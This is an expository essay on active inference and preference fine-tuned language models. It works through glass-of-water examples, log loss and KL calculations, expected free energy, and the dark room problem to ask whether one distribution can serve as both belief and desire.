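# Can One Probability Distribution Hold Both Beliefs and Preferences? Active Inference and Preference Fine-Tuned Language Models

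## Beliefs, preferences and predictive distributions

Can one set of probabilities represent both what is likely and what an agent wants? Standard decision theory avoids the question by giving the agent probabilities for how likely each outcome is and utilities for how good it is. Active inference, a theory of brain and behavior from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, has no separate utilities. It makes an agent's preferences part of its expectations about what it will observe. Developers of language models do something that looks similar, though for practical reasons. They further train a text-predicting network to give more probability to text that people like.

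### Direction of fit

Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change to match the world, while a desire moves the agent to change the world to match it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, the distinction goes back to work by Elizabeth Anscombe, John Searle and Lloyd Humberstone. Beliefs and desires also fail differently, since a desire can go unsatisfied but cannot be false in the way a belief can.

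A thirsty person has an opaque glass on her desk. She thinks she finished it an hour ago, so she assigns an 80% probability to its being empty and 20% to its being full. She wants it to be full. If she looks in and sees no water, her belief should move to nearly 100% empty. Her desire should stay the same, so she walks to the tap. The most widely held theory of desire in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) fits this case well: to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Because this definition includes belief, a person who strongly wants water but is wrong about where the tap is will walk to the wrong place.

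Suppose her wish for a full glass is also a set of probabilities, 99% full and 1% empty, and she has to hold both attitudes in one distribution. If she keeps only the 20/80 forecast, she has no reason to get out of her chair, because the forecast doesn't include her wish for a full glass. Keeping only the 99/1 wish would make her expect a full glass and lift an empty one to her mouth. Averaging the two gives about 60% full, which is a bad forecast and understates how much she wants the glass to be full.

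Proponents of active inference nonetheless think that one kind of state can be both a belief and a preference. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston, 2018) equates the value of an outcome with the logarithm of its prior probability, so preferred outcomes are those with high prior probability. The agent then chooses plans using a score called expected free energy, which combines how likely a plan is to lead to those outcomes with how much it should reduce the agent's uncertainty. On this account, the thirsty person goes to the tap because she expects not to be thirsty.

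Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), object that a single state cannot be both a belief and a desire at the same moment. Their example is a hand reaching for a mug. In the active-inference account of movement, the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug and gives this prediction so much weight that the muscles make it true. But more weight on the prediction means less weight on the sensory evidence that the hand is still at the person's side. Yet people watch their hands as they reach and correct the movement if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy might mix belief and desire, but deny that all of them do.

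*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) describes a related difficulty, raised by the philosopher Colin Klein, that applies directly to the glass of water. If the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" drives the drinking, it has to resist evidence. Otherwise a few thirsty hours without a drink would teach the person that she doesn't drink when thirsty. But the prediction should change at once when she learns that the water is contaminated. An agent with separate desires can stop wanting the tap water without changing its other beliefs.

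Among the theory's defenders, Krupnik (2025) argues in *Born to act* that the split between belief and desire is unnecessary, and reviews proposals that treat the strength of a desire as the agent's confidence that an action will lead to a preferred state. Junker and colleagues, who concede more to the critics, point out that newer versions of the theory keep a distribution over preferred outcomes alongside the agent's estimate of its current state, so the agent can believe that the glass is empty and prefer it full. That seems right, but such an agent has two distributions. The objections are strongest against the older version, which relies on optimistic predictions alone.

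### Measuring a predictive distribution

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to what comes next, or to each possible answer to a question. After the words "She looked into the glass and found it", a language model might give 0.5 to "empty", 0.25 to "full" and 0.25 to everything else. Anyone who has the model's weights can read these probabilities directly, which nobody can do with a person's.

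Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the next word is "empty", the surprisal is $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit; if it is "full", the surprisal is 2 bits. An event with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and a word with probability 1/1024 has a surprisal of 10 bits.

Log loss is average surprisal over many cases. Suppose the glass on the desk is really empty on eight days out of ten. A forecaster who says 80% empty every day has a log loss of

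$$0.8 \times 0.32 + 0.2 \times 2.32 = 0.72 \text{ bits.}$$

Someone who uses the thirsty person's preferences as a forecast, and says 99% full every day, does much worse:

$$0.8 \times 6.64 + 0.2 \times 0.01 = 5.32 \text{ bits.}$$

No other fixed forecast scores better here than 80% does. Log loss is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities.

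KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is zero only when the two distributions are equal. With $p$ as the true frequencies (80% empty) and $q$ as the wishful forecast (1% empty), it is 4.60 bits, which equals the gap between the two log losses above. The order matters because the first distribution weights the average. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 2.22 bits.

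Calibration is agreement between probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives 80% to each of 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If 60 are right, it is overconfident. Calibration is a weaker property than accuracy. If a glass is empty on 80% of days, a forecaster who says "80% empty" every day is calibrated without ever looking at it. Another forecaster who looks first, gives 99% to whatever she sees, and is right 99 times in 100 is just as well calibrated, but her log loss is 0.08 bits rather than 0.72. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) notes that people can rely on calibrated uncertainty when the stakes are high, and gives this as one reason to care about a language model's whole distribution and not only its single best output.

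The log loss formula also appears in planning. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple kind of planner that scores a plan by the average surprisal of the states it would lead to, measured under the agent's preference distribution. For the thirsty person, staying in the chair scores 5.32 bits, by the same calculation as before. If walking to the tap results in a full glass with probability 0.95, that plan scores 0.35 bits, although her preferences haven't changed. A planner lowers the score by changing what happens, whereas a forecaster changes the forecast. The same formula can therefore serve either direction of fit, depending on which of the two distributions the agent holds fixed.

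### From predicting text to pleasing people

Developers make a base model by pretraining a network on a very large body of text, split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the network produces a predictive distribution over the next token, and training adjusts its weights to lower the surprisal of the actual next token. Korbak and colleagues note that this amounts to minimizing a KL divergence from the distribution of the training text.

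Pretraining has the direction of fit of a belief, since the model changes to match the text, which stays fixed. But the model is fitted to text rather than to the world, so if a false sentence is common on the web, a good base model should give it high probability in the contexts where people write it. Predicting a web page is also a different task from helping someone. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) stress this difference when they explain why they trained the base model GPT-3 further.

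The outline of their procedure is still standard. The team hired 40 contractors as labelers and first trained GPT-3 to imitate demonstrations of good answers to about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked several model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which outputs people would prefer for a given prompt. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of high-scoring answers. Labelers preferred the outputs of the largest resulting model to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

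Korbak and colleagues show that a model that maximizes reward alone would put all probability on the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward model captured human preferences perfectly. Preference fine-tuning therefore usually subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model and a reference model, which is the same network before this step. With the penalty, the optimum is the reference model's distribution reweighted toward high-reward outputs. The link to active inference is fairly close here, because Nuijten and colleagues read a preference distribution as exponentiated reward, and Korbak and colleagues turn the reward for a text into probabilities in the same way.

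Labelers say which outputs they prefer, not how likely each output is. Fine-tuning then uses their answers to adjust the same probabilities that previously described what people write. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

Terminology is loose here. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses "post-training" for everything after the large-scale training on web text. This includes preference fine-tuning, some methods of which, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. Post-training can also include training the model to imitate example dialogues, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. A difference between a base model and a finished assistant could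 come from any of these kinds of training.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Language models offer a test of the one-distribution idea because researchers can measure the same network before and after its developers add preferences. They can't do this with a brain, which has needs from the start. The best material comes from developers who also release the intermediate versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides checkpoints from every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, so researchers can compare the base model with the versions after imitation training, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. However, the developers deliberately included instruction data and examples of step-by-step reasoning in a late phase of base training, to prepare the models for the later stages. A comparison that starts from such a base model may therefore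 understate the total effect of teaching a model to be an assistant.

There is also a question of how far the analogy with active inference goes. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, concluded that language models fit the theory except in one respect: they lacked a tight loop between acting on the world and perceiving the results. Models that run commands and read the output have narrowed that gap since. A more awkward point, for the purposes of a test, is that a language model's predictive distribution doubles as its way of acting. If "full" has probability 0.25 and the model samples from its distribution, it writes "full" a quarter of the time. So when fine-tuning raises that number to 0.6, it is unclear whether the model now expects full glasses or merely writes about them more. An experiment could find changes of several kinds:

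- Changed behavior. The fine-tuned model writes more stories in which the thirsty character finds water. Novelists do this too, without any false beliefs about glasses, so a change in what a model writes is weak evidence about what it would forecast.
- Changed stated probabilities. Researchers describe the situation and ask for the chance that the glass is full, or read off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as answers. They can then check the numbers against what happened, using log loss and calibration. If the fine-tuned model gives too much probability to the pleasant outcome, preference has leaked into forecasting.
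- Changed internal information. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as its input, and see whether it can recover the truth. A probe may succeed where the model's own answer fails. In that case the information is still in the network, though the answer does not reflect it.

A model's answers can fail to reflect the information it represents internally. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, measuring answers and internal information separately. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers somewhat worse on average. Another task used true and false statements, some of them negated. Probes recovered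 the truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use it in their answers, and post-training corrected this. So a bad answer does not establish that a base model lacks the information or that training erased it from a fine-tuned one.

Neither task involves an outcome that anyone would prefer, so the results aren't direct evidence about wishful forecasting. They do give a reason to be careful about attributing changes in a model's judgments to preference optimization. In the two model families for which Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage, the authorship judgments changed while the models were learning to imitate example dialogues, before any preference optimization.

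## How active inference writes preferences as priors

Active inference has two ways of turning a preference into a probability, and Junker and colleagues think that both critics and defenders fail to distinguish them. Both are named after predictive processing, the broader family of theories in which the brain works by predicting its sensory input. In the older one, which they call optimistic predictive processing, the agent predicts that it will be in favorable states and then acts to make the prediction true. In the newer one, preference predictive processing, the agent forecasts what each plan would lead to and compares the forecasts with a separate preference prior, a distribution that gives preferred outcomes high probability.

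### Making an optimistic prediction come true

Both versions rely on variational free energy, which scores an agent's estimate of the state of the world. The agent cannot see the state $s$ directly. It has a prior $P(s)$ and a likelihood $P(o \mid s)$, the probability of each observation $o$ in each state. After an observation it settles on an estimate $Q(s)$, which has the score

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{Q(s)}\big[\log_2 P(o \mid s)\big].$$

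The first term measures how far the estimate has moved from the prior, and the second how badly it accounts for the observation. (The literature uses natural logarithms; base 2 keeps everything in bits.) Bayes' rule gives another way to write the same quantity:

$$F = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)\big) - \log_2 P(o).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so $F$ is never smaller than the surprisal of the observation, and it equals the surprisal when the estimate is the exact Bayesian answer. The exact answer is often impractical to compute, so the agent lowers $F$ instead.

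The thirsty person with the opaque glass nudges the desk and listens for a slosh. She would hear one with probability 0.9 if the glass is full and, because a vase on the desk might also slosh, with probability 0.2 if it is empty. She hears nothing. If she keeps her earlier estimate of a 20% chance that the glass is full, $F$ is 0.92 bits. If she updates by Bayes' rule, her estimate drops to 3% and $F$ falls to 0.60 bits, which is the surprisal of silence and the lowest value she can reach by changing her beliefs.

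She can lower the surprisal of her later observations by acting, and the optimistic version bases motivation on this. Suppose her prior is that the glass is 99% likely to be full, so seeing no water in it would be very surprising. If evidence can't change that prior, she can only get rid of the surprise by filling the glass. A review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a textbook by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston, quotes its example of a driver who wants to travel at 90 miles an hour. The driver keeps the speedometer reading steady by varying the pedal movements with the wind and the slope.

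The problem is that the thirsty person also uses this prior to interpret evidence. If she starts out 99% confident that the glass is full, silence after the nudge leaves her 93% confident that it contains water. With a prior that left out her preference, she would be 3% confident. Junker and colleagues cite the philosopher Wanja Wiese, who accepts that adaptive action on this account involves "systematic misrepresentations of the environment".

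One early simulation by Friston and colleagues avoided this problem by making the prediction achievable. As Junker and colleagues describe it, the agent first watched the correct sequence of events without being able to intervene, and learned to expect it. Once the agent could act, it reproduced what it had seen, but someone had to know the solution beforehand.

Junker and colleagues also object that an agent with two equally attractive options, and equally firm predictions about each, has no way to break the tie. This objection seems weaker, since expected utility theory doesn't break ties either.

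### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Friston and colleagues introduced the newer version in 2015. In it, the agent no longer has to assume that things will go well. It needs three sets of numbers, labeled A, B and C. A gives the probability of each observation in each state, B describes how states change under each action, and C contains the preferences. The agent updates A and B from experience, while C usually stays as the modeler set it.

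Write $Q(o \mid \pi)$ for what the agent predicts it will observe under plan $\pi$, and $C(o)$ for the preference prior. Expected free energy takes the average surprisal of the outcomes under the preference prior and subtracts the information gain, which is how far the observations would shift the agent's estimate of the state on average:

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 C(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{Q(s \mid o, \pi)}{Q(s \mid \pi)}\right].$$

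If the plan affects observations only through the state, Bayes' rule says that the fraction equals $P(o \mid s)/Q(o \mid \pi)$. Substitute this, and group $Q(o \mid \pi)$ with $C(o)$:

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o \mid \pi)\,\|\,C(o)\big)}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H(P(o \mid s))\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the average surprisal of outcomes under their own distribution. Risk compares what the agent predicts under the plan with what it prefers. Ambiguity measures how noisy the observations would be even if the agent knew which state it was in, and it doesn't depend on preferences.

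The thirsty person has the same 99% preference and the same two plans as before: look into the glass on her desk, which is full with probability 0.2, or take it to the kitchen tap, which works with probability 0.95. She can now also use a garden tap, which always works, but it is dark there and she would misjudge whether a glass is full 5% of the time. All figures other than probabilities are in bits.

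| Plan | Surprisal under preferences | Information gain | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and look | 5.32 | 0.72 | 4.60 | 0 | 4.60 |
| Kitchen tap | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Garden tap | 0.35 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The total is the difference between the first two numeric columns and also the sum of the next two. Staying does badly because its forecast is so far from her preference.

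To choose a plan, agents usually turn the scores into probabilities. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) uses a rule in which a plan's probability falls exponentially with its expected free energy. The probability also falls with the plan's variational free energy, which is high when the plan fits badly with what the agent has observed so far. If the agent uses expected free energy alone, it has a 4% chance of staying and a 96% chance of going to the kitchen tap.

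Each tap gives the agent a 95% chance of seeing a full glass, so their risk is the same and only their ambiguity differs. The garden tap never fails, but the agent favors the kitchen tap, giving up some reliability in order to know whether it has water.

### Log probability as utility

Expected utility theory tells an agent to maximize the average utility of its outcomes. The first term of expected free energy asks for the same thing if the utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its preferred probability, which is the equation that Pezzulo and colleagues make. The translation also runs the other way. Given utilities $u(o)$, a modeler can set

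$$C(o) = \frac{2^{u(o)}}{\sum_{o'} 2^{u(o')}}.$$

A 99/1 preference for a full glass is then a utility gap of 6.63 bits. Torresan and colleagues cite a proof by Lancelot Da Costa and colleagues that an agent with preferences of this form maximizes reward over a limited horizon if it plans recursively.

An active inference agent can still choose differently from an expected utility maximizer. Suppose someone's preference prior is 70% coffee and 30% tea. A machine that always makes coffee has a risk of 0.51 bits. A faulty machine that makes tea 30% of the time has a risk of zero, because its output matches the preference prior exactly. If there is no ambiguity in either case, the agent picks the faulty machine, while an expected utility maximizer with the same log utilities would pick the reliable one. They differ because the active inference agent also counts information gain as a benefit,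 and only the faulty machine leaves something to find out.

Sharper preferences reduce this effect, so the scale of the utilities matters. Doubling every utility changes no decision in expected utility theory, but in active inference it turns a 70/30 preference into roughly 84/16 and makes the agent less willing to give up coffee for information.

Unlike utilities, probabilities also have to sum to one. If a modeler splits "full glass" into "full and cold" and "full and warm", with 49.5% each, each outcome is now one bit worse than a full glass used to be, though the person's preferences haven't changed. The modeler can correct for this by raising the total for full glasses to about 99.5%, but then the preferred probability of a category depends on both how good its outcomes are and how many the modeler has listed. An outcome with a preferred probability of zero also has a utility of minus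 infinity, so no benefit could justify even the smallest chance of it.

### Preferences that the model cannot express

Papers on active inference have often used $P(o)$ both for the observations an agent prefers and for those its model predicts overall. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues distinguish the two by giving preferences their own target distribution. They then examine what follows if this target must share parts of the agent's model of the world.

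Some derivations need preferences over hidden states as well as observations, and connect the two through the agent's ordinary likelihood. The preferred distribution over observations must then be a mixture of the observation distributions that the states produce. If the thirsty person can only listen, the overall probability of a slosh must lie between 0.2, when the glass is certainly empty, and 0.9, when it is certainly full. A preference of 0.99 for hearing a slosh would require a preferred probability of about 113% for a full glass and minus 13% for an empty one, which is impossible. The modeler can choose preferences over observations freely only if every state produces its own observation with certainty.

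Champion and colleagues say this is a problem for derivations but does not stop anyone from building a working agent. A program that has preferences over observations alone can use 0.99 and still plan sensibly.

Existing derivations only partly support the claim that the different formulas for expected free energy are one theory. The literature has four formulas, including the two above and a version of "risk plus ambiguity" that measures risk over states. Champion and colleagues can connect all four by starting from risk over observations, but the state-based formulas come out as upper bounds, and nobody has derived that starting point from first principles. Risk over states can be derived from first principles, but it yields only two of the four formulas. In 2023, Friston and colleagues found conditions under which all four agree, but these require sensing with almost no noise.

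It is therefore safer to define preferences over states. This is hard when a neural network learns its own states, because the modeler may not be able to tell what any of them represent.

In an appendix to the same paper, Champion and colleagues prove a result that bears more directly on whether one distribution can hold both beliefs and preferences. If the target shares the agent's likelihood and posterior, the agent draws the same conclusions about states from an observation whether it is forecasting or representing what it wants. The preferred distribution over states must then equal the agent's prior over states.

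The glass example shows why. After silence, a prior of 20% that the glass is full becomes 3%, while a preference of 99% becomes 93%. Both calculations use the same likelihood, so they can give the same answer only if the prior and the preference are equal, which would mean that the agent expects exactly what it wants. Champion and colleagues find this problem in a 2019 paper by Parr and Friston. More recent treatments avoid it.

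### Hard, soft and shaped preferences

Active inference specifies how to use a preference prior but not which one to choose. Torresan and colleagues tested four kinds in a three-by-three grid. The agents started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right. They could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. They considered 256 four-move plans, six of which reach the goal. The experiment ran ten agents with each kind of prior for 200 episodes.

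A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on the goal square, while a soft one spreads it out, with more on squares closer to the goal. Either kind can also be shaped, which means the agent gets a different preference prior for each time step, and together these priors mark out a route.

Agents with hard, shaped preferences did best, with all ten reaching the goal in every episode from the eighth onward. Agents with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn the task and still failed occasionally afterward. Without shaping, success rates fell sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, and in most episodes at least 60% of the agents reached the goal. Unshaped agents spent 15% of the time at the goal with soft preferences and 14.2% with hard ones, but with only ten agents in each group, this is weak evidence of a real difference. The maximum is probably 20%, since the shortest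 route uses all four moves and an agent can be on the goal square only at the last of five steps.

The unshaped agents sometimes gave a failing plan a higher probability than a successful one because they had hardly ever tried the failing plan. Made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the preference prior puts 92% on the goal and 1% on each of the other eight squares. A successful plan that the agent knows well passes through three unwanted squares before reaching the goal. Each adds 6.64 bits of risk, for a total of about 20 bits. With an unfamiliar plan, the agent predicts that it is equally likely to be on any of the nine squares at every step. That plan's risk is only 2.75 bits per step, or 11 bits over the same four steps, because an even spread over all the squares is closer to the preference prior than a confident prediction of an unwanted square.

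The agents mostly got to the goal anyway. They chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that recommended it, rather than just following the most probable plan. Trying unfamiliar plans also taught them more about the grid. The unshaped agents eventually found all six routes, while the shaped ones settled on one.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing a preference prior is effectively the same as designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. Hard preferences correspond to sparse rewards, soft preferences to dense rewards, and shaping to rewarding intermediate steps. The agents' preferences stayed fixed while their beliefs about movement changed with experience, so the study did not test whether a single distribution can serve as both.

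### Whether the models contain desires

In *Beyond desire?* (2020), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that active inference doesn't need desires as a separate kind of state, because they emerge as webs of prior beliefs. In his account, to want something is to predict what one would observe after acting in a certain way. The prediction is false at first, and acting removes the error. How strongly a desire moves someone depends on its precision, which is the weight the brain gives that prediction relative to others. A passing urge differs from a long-term ambition mainly in timescale. The account is appealing because it treats perception, movement and motivation as the same operation.

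Yon and colleagues' main objection is that one state cannot represent both where the hand is and where it should be. *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) raises the same objection. Yon and colleagues also give two clinical cases that are hard to describe with only one kind of state. People with a drug addiction can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things that they believe will have no effect.

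In 2020, Yon and colleagues also suggested a solution that they said nobody had yet tried. Newer models already had separate predictions about the world and about possible actions, and theorists could treat these as beliefs and desires.

In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) respond to the worry that the mathematics of active inference has no term for desire, and so conflicts with the everyday explanation of action by beliefs, desires and intentions. Their answer depends on distinguishing between different formulations of the theory. According to Junker and colleagues, they find terms within expected free energy that play the role of desires, including having the right direction of fit.

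Parr, Pezzulo and Friston disagree with this reading in their textbook. They write that using expected free energy gives the agent an implicit prior belief that it will realize its preferences, so belief replaces value altogether. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature means any probability distribution, and that a state is a desire because of the role it plays. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but has only encountered blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere and still prefers red. In the optimistic version, a dieter has to stubbornly predict that she won't eat the cake, whereas in the newer version she can predict that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose a plan without it.

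Junker and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about the models people actually build. In these models, the preference prior guides choices and evidence about the world doesn't change it, even though it is called a prior belief.

Their argument is less complete about where preferences come from. Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed in 2021 that agents learn preferences by Bayesian updating, the same way they learn about the world, so an agent comes to prefer whatever it observes most often. Junker and colleagues illustrate this with a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it for life. In Sajid and colleagues' own simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than the goal learned to seek out the obstacles. Preferences learned this way move closer to the agent's expectations, so the problem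 with the optimistic version returns even though C is still a separate set of numbers.

So Junker and colleagues think active inference can't be both parsimonious and complete. With one kind of state and one rule for updating it, the theory leaves some of motivation unexplained. Adding a different learning rule for preferences, such as one from reinforcement learning, would explain how a diner can dislike a dish after a single bite, but active inference would then have separate beliefs and desires, much like the theories it was meant to simplify.

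## The dark room problem

An agent whose only aim is to avoid surprising observations should, it seems, find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Nothing in the room changes, so the agent can soon predict everything it will see and hear. People and most other animals don't live like this, which is a problem for a theory that explains motivation as reducing surprisal. Any system that can make its own predictions easier could take the same shortcut, including a language model whose developers reward it for confidence.

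Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, traces the idea to David Mumford, who in 1992 compared perfect prediction of the world to nirvana. Mumford meant this as an observation about the brain, but Klein considers it a serious objection.

Bad forecasting can't explain why an agent would leave the dark room when it gets hungry. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), the psychologists Sun and Firestone repeat Klein's point that hunger in a dark room is very easy to predict, because it gets steadily worse until the agent dies. An agent that forecasts this correctly makes hardly any errors along the way.

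### Surprise depends on the creature

*Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) is the best-known reply, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark). The physicist distinguishes the entropy of the sensory signal from its average surprisal under the agent's model. In a dark room the signal never varies, so its entropy is zero, but an agent that expected something else will still find it surprising, much as someone who turns up for a football match is surprised to find the ground empty. Only animals that have evolved to live in places like caves should find constant darkness unsurprising.

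Suppose a creature's model gives darkness a probability of 0.05 and each of ten lit scenes a probability of 0.095. Darkness then has a surprisal of $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and a lit scene has a surprisal of 2.35 nats, so the creature does better outside the dark room.

This result depends on how many lit scenes there are. If the creature spreads the same 95% evenly over 20 scenes, each scene has a surprisal of 3.05 nats, slightly more than darkness. The creature should then stay in the room, even though it expects to see darkness only 5% of the time. Friston and colleagues say that agents which predict rich, stimulating environments will leave as soon as they can. If only surprisal matters, that is true only when darkness is less probable than the particular things they would see outside, and each of those becomes less probable in a richer world.

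Thornton, the information theorist in the dialogue, objects more generally that almost any behavior reduces surprise under some model. He imagines four camera robots at a football ground, each with a different way of assigning probabilities to what it sees. When a pink blob appears in the image, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges, another does nothing, a third wanders off until it finds a tartan flag, and the fourth recognizes an elephant on the pitch and flees. The physicist replies that evolution, or a designer, would select the robot with the lowest average free energy. The philosopher points out that this comparison needs a niche and a timescale. The physicist thinks the theory supplies both, but the philosopher remains unconvinced.

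Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, treats the dark room problem as several related concerns. One is whether the theory has any empirical content when it covers so much. Others are whether it can specify which environment an organism acts to occupy, if not the dark room, and whether it can explain how the organism explores and exploits that environment. The example above stipulates an answer to the question about the environment by giving darkness a low probability.

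Sun and Firestone question whether the reply has empirical content. They compare it with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing, which Noam Chomsky criticized as an explanation that would fit any behavior. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they won't linger there, one could equally say that they give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds.

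### Letting the creature learn

The creature's probabilities have stayed fixed so far. But Friston and colleagues say that prior beliefs are "updated and optimized" because they are part of the model. They also say that the visitor to the empty football ground stops being surprised after realizing that the match is tomorrow.

Suppose the creature's prior is equivalent to 20 observations, with one of darkness and 1.9 of each lit scene. Every new observation adds one to the matching count. After 100 dark moments, the probability of darkness is 101/120, or 84%. The surprisal of darkness is then only 0.17 nats, compared with 4.15 nats for a lit scene, so the creature should stay where it is. The answer already changes after the first dark moment, when darkness has a count of 2 and each lit scene has 1.9.

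So the reply needs a prior that experience doesn't revise. In *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*, Baltieri and Buckley (2019) suggest that the paradox is a legacy of cognitivism, the traditional view that a mind works by building an accurate internal model of the world and computing with it. An accurate model of life in a dark room predicts darkness. If the model only has to produce useful behavior, the creature can keep expecting light and act on that expectation, which gets it out of the room. But the probabilities behind its behavior are then no longer a good forecast. This leaves open whether one distribution can be both a forecast and a motive.

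### Klein's dilemma

Klein turns this into a dilemma in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), which Junker and colleagues summarize. As with the contaminated water, a prediction must resist revision to drive action, but the agent must revise it to learn what is worth wanting.

Klein starts from David Lewis's claim that any values can be combined with any beliefs. Two people can agree about every property of a glass of wine while only one wants to drink it. If Lewis is right, learning what the world is like and learning what to want are separate processes, and a single rule for updating predictions can't do both.

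The creature has a problem whether its prior is fixed or learned. Suppose one of its ten lit scenes is a pond where it drinks, and the pond becomes poisonous. If the prior is fixed, the creature keeps going back. If the creature learns its prior by counting observations, each visit raises the pond's probability, even when the water makes the creature sick, so the creature is drawn there more strongly.

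### Precision and optimism

Defenders often appeal to precision, which in the example is the number of observations the prior counts for. If the prior counts for a million, the creature needs 45,000 dark observations before it starts to favor darkness. At one observation a second, that takes twelve and a half hours. A large enough prior would keep it out of the dark for life, but then a few bad experiences at the pond would have no effect either. High precision therefore resolves only one side of the dilemma, unless precision can vary.

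In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), a reply to Sun and Firestone, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark propose that predictive agents have to be optimistic, for example by continuing to predict adequate blood glucose throughout a famine. These predictions vary in precision. Some are very precise from birth, while others become precise through habit or through learning from parents and peers. Their ranking can also change, as when a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily outweigh the bodily ones. Whether a state works as a goal or a belief depends on how confident the agent is that it can bring about the expected outcome. A child who sees herself as a math whiz and then does badly at math may lower her expectations, turning a goal into a belief.

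The math example shows how an agent gives up a goal it can't reach, so it doesn't help with the pond, which is still easy to reach. Van de Cruys and colleagues could say that the creature also has an innate, very precise prediction that it won't be sick, which overrides its prediction of drinking there. That might work, but the innate prediction would then have the same role as an aversion to sickness.

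Junker and colleagues ask what sets the precision. If the agent raises it for the predictions it would like to come true, the explanation still relies on desire, now described as precision. The explanation also seems to need a second agent inside the first to adjust the precision. A defender has to show that ordinary Bayesian learning produces the right precision in the right circumstances.

In their answer, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone raise the opposite case. Someone going out for the evening predicts that she will drink too much, so she takes less cash and asks her friends to keep an eye on her. If confident predictions fulfill themselves, this one should make her drink more, and her friends, who now expect it too, should encourage her. Similarly, investors who expect a crash don't try to cause one. Van de Cruys and colleagues have a partial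 answer. They say that precise predictions about the body's own movements are especially suited to producing action. That explains the investors, but lifting a glass is a bodily movement, so the drinker remains a difficult case.

### Conditions and evolved expectations

Another option is to build exceptions into the prediction, such as "when I am thirsty, I drink water, unless the water is unsafe". Sun and Firestone add religious fasts and hunger strikes. They ask how such exceptions could get into a prediction that is supposed to be unrevisable, given that nobody is born knowing the rules of a fast. They also think a prediction with enough exceptions describes what people do without explaining it. Junker and colleagues object that the agent would need a virtually unlimited list of conditions. Even 20 yes-or-no conditions have more than a million combinations. An agent could avoid most of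 this complexity by storing how much it values water, health and keeping the fast, and working out what to do when they conflict, but those stored values would be desires.

Evolved priors are a better answer for basic needs. Friston and colleagues point out that a body can have built-in assumptions that experience doesn't rewrite, such as the wavelengths of light its receptors respond to. An inherited expectation of a certain body temperature could likewise survive any number of cold nights. Sun and Firestone respond by imagining a "Homeostatic Room" that has an intravenous drip, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs, but that most people would still leave eventually.

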